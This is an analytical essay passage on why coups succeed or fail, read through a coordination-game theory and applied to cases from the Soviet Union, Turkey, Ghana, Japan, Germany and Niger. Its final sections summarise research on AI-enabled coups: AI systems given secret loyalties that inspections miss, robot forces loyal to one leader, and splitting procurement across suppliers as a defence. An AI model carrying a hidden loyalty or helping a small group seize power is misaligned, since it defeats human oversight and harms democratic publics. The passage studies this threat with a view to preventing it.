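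The Soviet plotters of August 1991 started from a much stronger position. They removed President Mikhail Gorbachev, and according to The Strategy Bridge all the high-level officers supported them. Their main opponent, Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, had far less force. As Orbach tells it, following Singh, Yeltsin's side won by using misinformation to persuade the public and the army that the plotters were decrepit old men whose soldiers were leaving them in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey an order to attack the parliament, and they called off the attack. They had held power for three days. Defenders can therefore exploit the same weakness by convincing an attacker's followers that the attack is failing.

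In Turkey in July 2016, the plotters did what Singh would have advised and seized the state broadcaster. They also got into CNN Türk and the offices of the newspaper *Hürriyet*. But they failed to kill or capture President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that a single broadcast no longer determines what everyone believes, because a modern country has too many channels for plotters to silence. In the earlier calculation, officers who can check a claim against ten other sources will give it less weight.

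Ghana's coup of 4 June 1979 succeeded even though its leader, Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings, was a junior officer who began the day in custody. He was on trial for a failed mutiny three weeks earlier. Soldiers freed him, and he announced on the radio that the ranks had taken over. Loyal officers fought back, but General Fred Akuffo's military government fell that day. The coup exploited ordinary soldiers' anger at their commanders, and the broadcast led them to expect that other units would rise too. The government could do little in response because it relied on the same soldiers to carry out its orders.

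These cases fit Singh's theory reasonably well, but they also suggest that plotters can't make people believe whatever they like. Orbach makes this point with an attempted coup in Tokyo in February 1936. The army's leaders were divided until the emperor, whom even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered them to put it down. The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 told their colleagues that the whole army was with them. Many hesitated until the radio announced that Hitler was alive, and after that nobody believed the claim. Orbach takes both cases as evidence that ideology matters more than Singh allows. They can still fit Singh's game, since an officer who doesn't revere the emperor may expect other officers to obey him. But then the plotters' success depends heavily on loyalties that existed long before the coup and that a broadcast can't quickly change.

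The Strategy Bridge raises a related doubt about a coup attempt in Ghana in 1967. Singh thinks it came close because the plotters controlled the messages and left senior officers too confused to resist. It ended when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters. A government's popularity in the army may determine both whether plotters can broadcast and whether anyone believes them. If so, the broadcast matters less than it seems to.

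### Whether governments can remove the weakness

Rulers who fear their own armies take precautions that political scientists call coup-proofing. A common one is *counterbalancing*, setting up a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia that doesn't answer to the regular army. In the two-officer game, both players could do well under either government, but a guard that expects the new rulers to shoot its members can't do well under the new one. If joining a successful coup is worth −20 to the guard and fighting it is worth −10, the guard will fight no matter how likely the coup is to succeed. Other officers who know this can no longer assume that everyone will go along with the coup.

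Erica De Bruin finds that counterbalancing makes coups more likely to fail. But it doesn't seem to discourage officers from trying, and creating a new force can provoke an attempt because regular officers resent losing money and status to a rival. It also increases the risk that a coup will turn into a civil war, since two armed sides now have reason to fight. Quinlivan examines how coup-proofing also makes a country's forces weaker against foreign enemies.

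In 2023, General Abdourahamane Tiani, the head of Niger's presidential guard, overthrew the elected president using the force that was supposed to prevent a coup. On 28 August 2026, soldiers from the regular army tried to overthrow Tiani. Their targets included the presidential palace, the national television station and an air base in the capital, according to Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026). This time the guard stayed loyal. Diplomatic and security sources in allAfrica's *'We're Back in Control'* (2026) say it recaptured the base with Russian help. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup* predicts that the government will respond with purges, a stronger guard and more troops around the capital. That could leave fewer soldiers to fight jihadists elsewhere, and more defeats there could anger the army into attempting another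 coup.

Foreign troops have a similar effect to a loyal guard, because they don't have to live under whoever wins. ADF Magazine reports that a coup attempt in Benin failed in late 2025 after regional forces and the Nigerian air force intervened. Not every government has allies willing to send troops, and one that does depends on them for its survival.

Surviving a coup attempt may give a government some protection against the next one. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models officers who want to join a coup only if others do. Once a government has survived one attempt, everyone knows that it is fairly strong. Officers may then stay loyal however unhappy they become, because each expects the others to. Davidson describes a stronger form of this protection in the United States, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Such an expectation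 protects a government without the drawbacks of a rival army, but a government can't create one by decree. The third claim is therefore mostly true of new or unpopular governments, which can make a coup harder but can't remove the weakness, and much less true of long-established democracies.

### Coups that need fewer people

Every plotter so far needed other people to obey, and several failed because they could not count on that obedience. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. They point out that even dictators currently depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. If machines could do both jobs, a small group could do without the people it now has to persuade, frighten or fool. The report is about AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategic planning, weapons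 development and hacking, and it considers coups possible even in established democracies. It lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the most likely perpetrators.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders might openly build an AI workforce that is loyal only to them. In Filan's interview, Davidson says that under current law it might be entirely legal to program military robots to follow the head of state's instructions. Someone might instead give AI systems a secret loyalty that inspections fail to find. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. The third way depends on AI being much better than people at long political struggles, and Barak and Edelman doubt that it will be. The first two depend much less on cleverness. A robot soldier with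 a fixed loyalty does not need to guess which side will win, so it has no coordination game to play, and no one can make it switch sides with a broadcast.

How soon this matters depends on how far governments automate. An army that uses AI to plan its supplies still needs thousands of people to drive, load and shoot. But plotters wouldn't have to wait until machines replaced everyone. Davidson thinks secret control of 10% of a robot army could be enough to seize power if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, just as a tenth of a human army can win while the rest stand by.

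Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to make and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

The last proposal tries to make seizing power require many parties' cooperation again, but whether it works depends on what the uncompromised machines do. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of having sold systems with a secret loyalty. A government with one supplier has a 10% chance of losing control of its whole robot army. If three independent suppliers each provide a third, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one third is disloyal rises to 27%. By Davidson's own reasoning, a disloyal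 third could be enough if the other two-thirds did nothing. The other suppliers would have to build their machines to resist an illegal seizure of power, and someone would have to specify beforehand which orders count as an illegal seizure.
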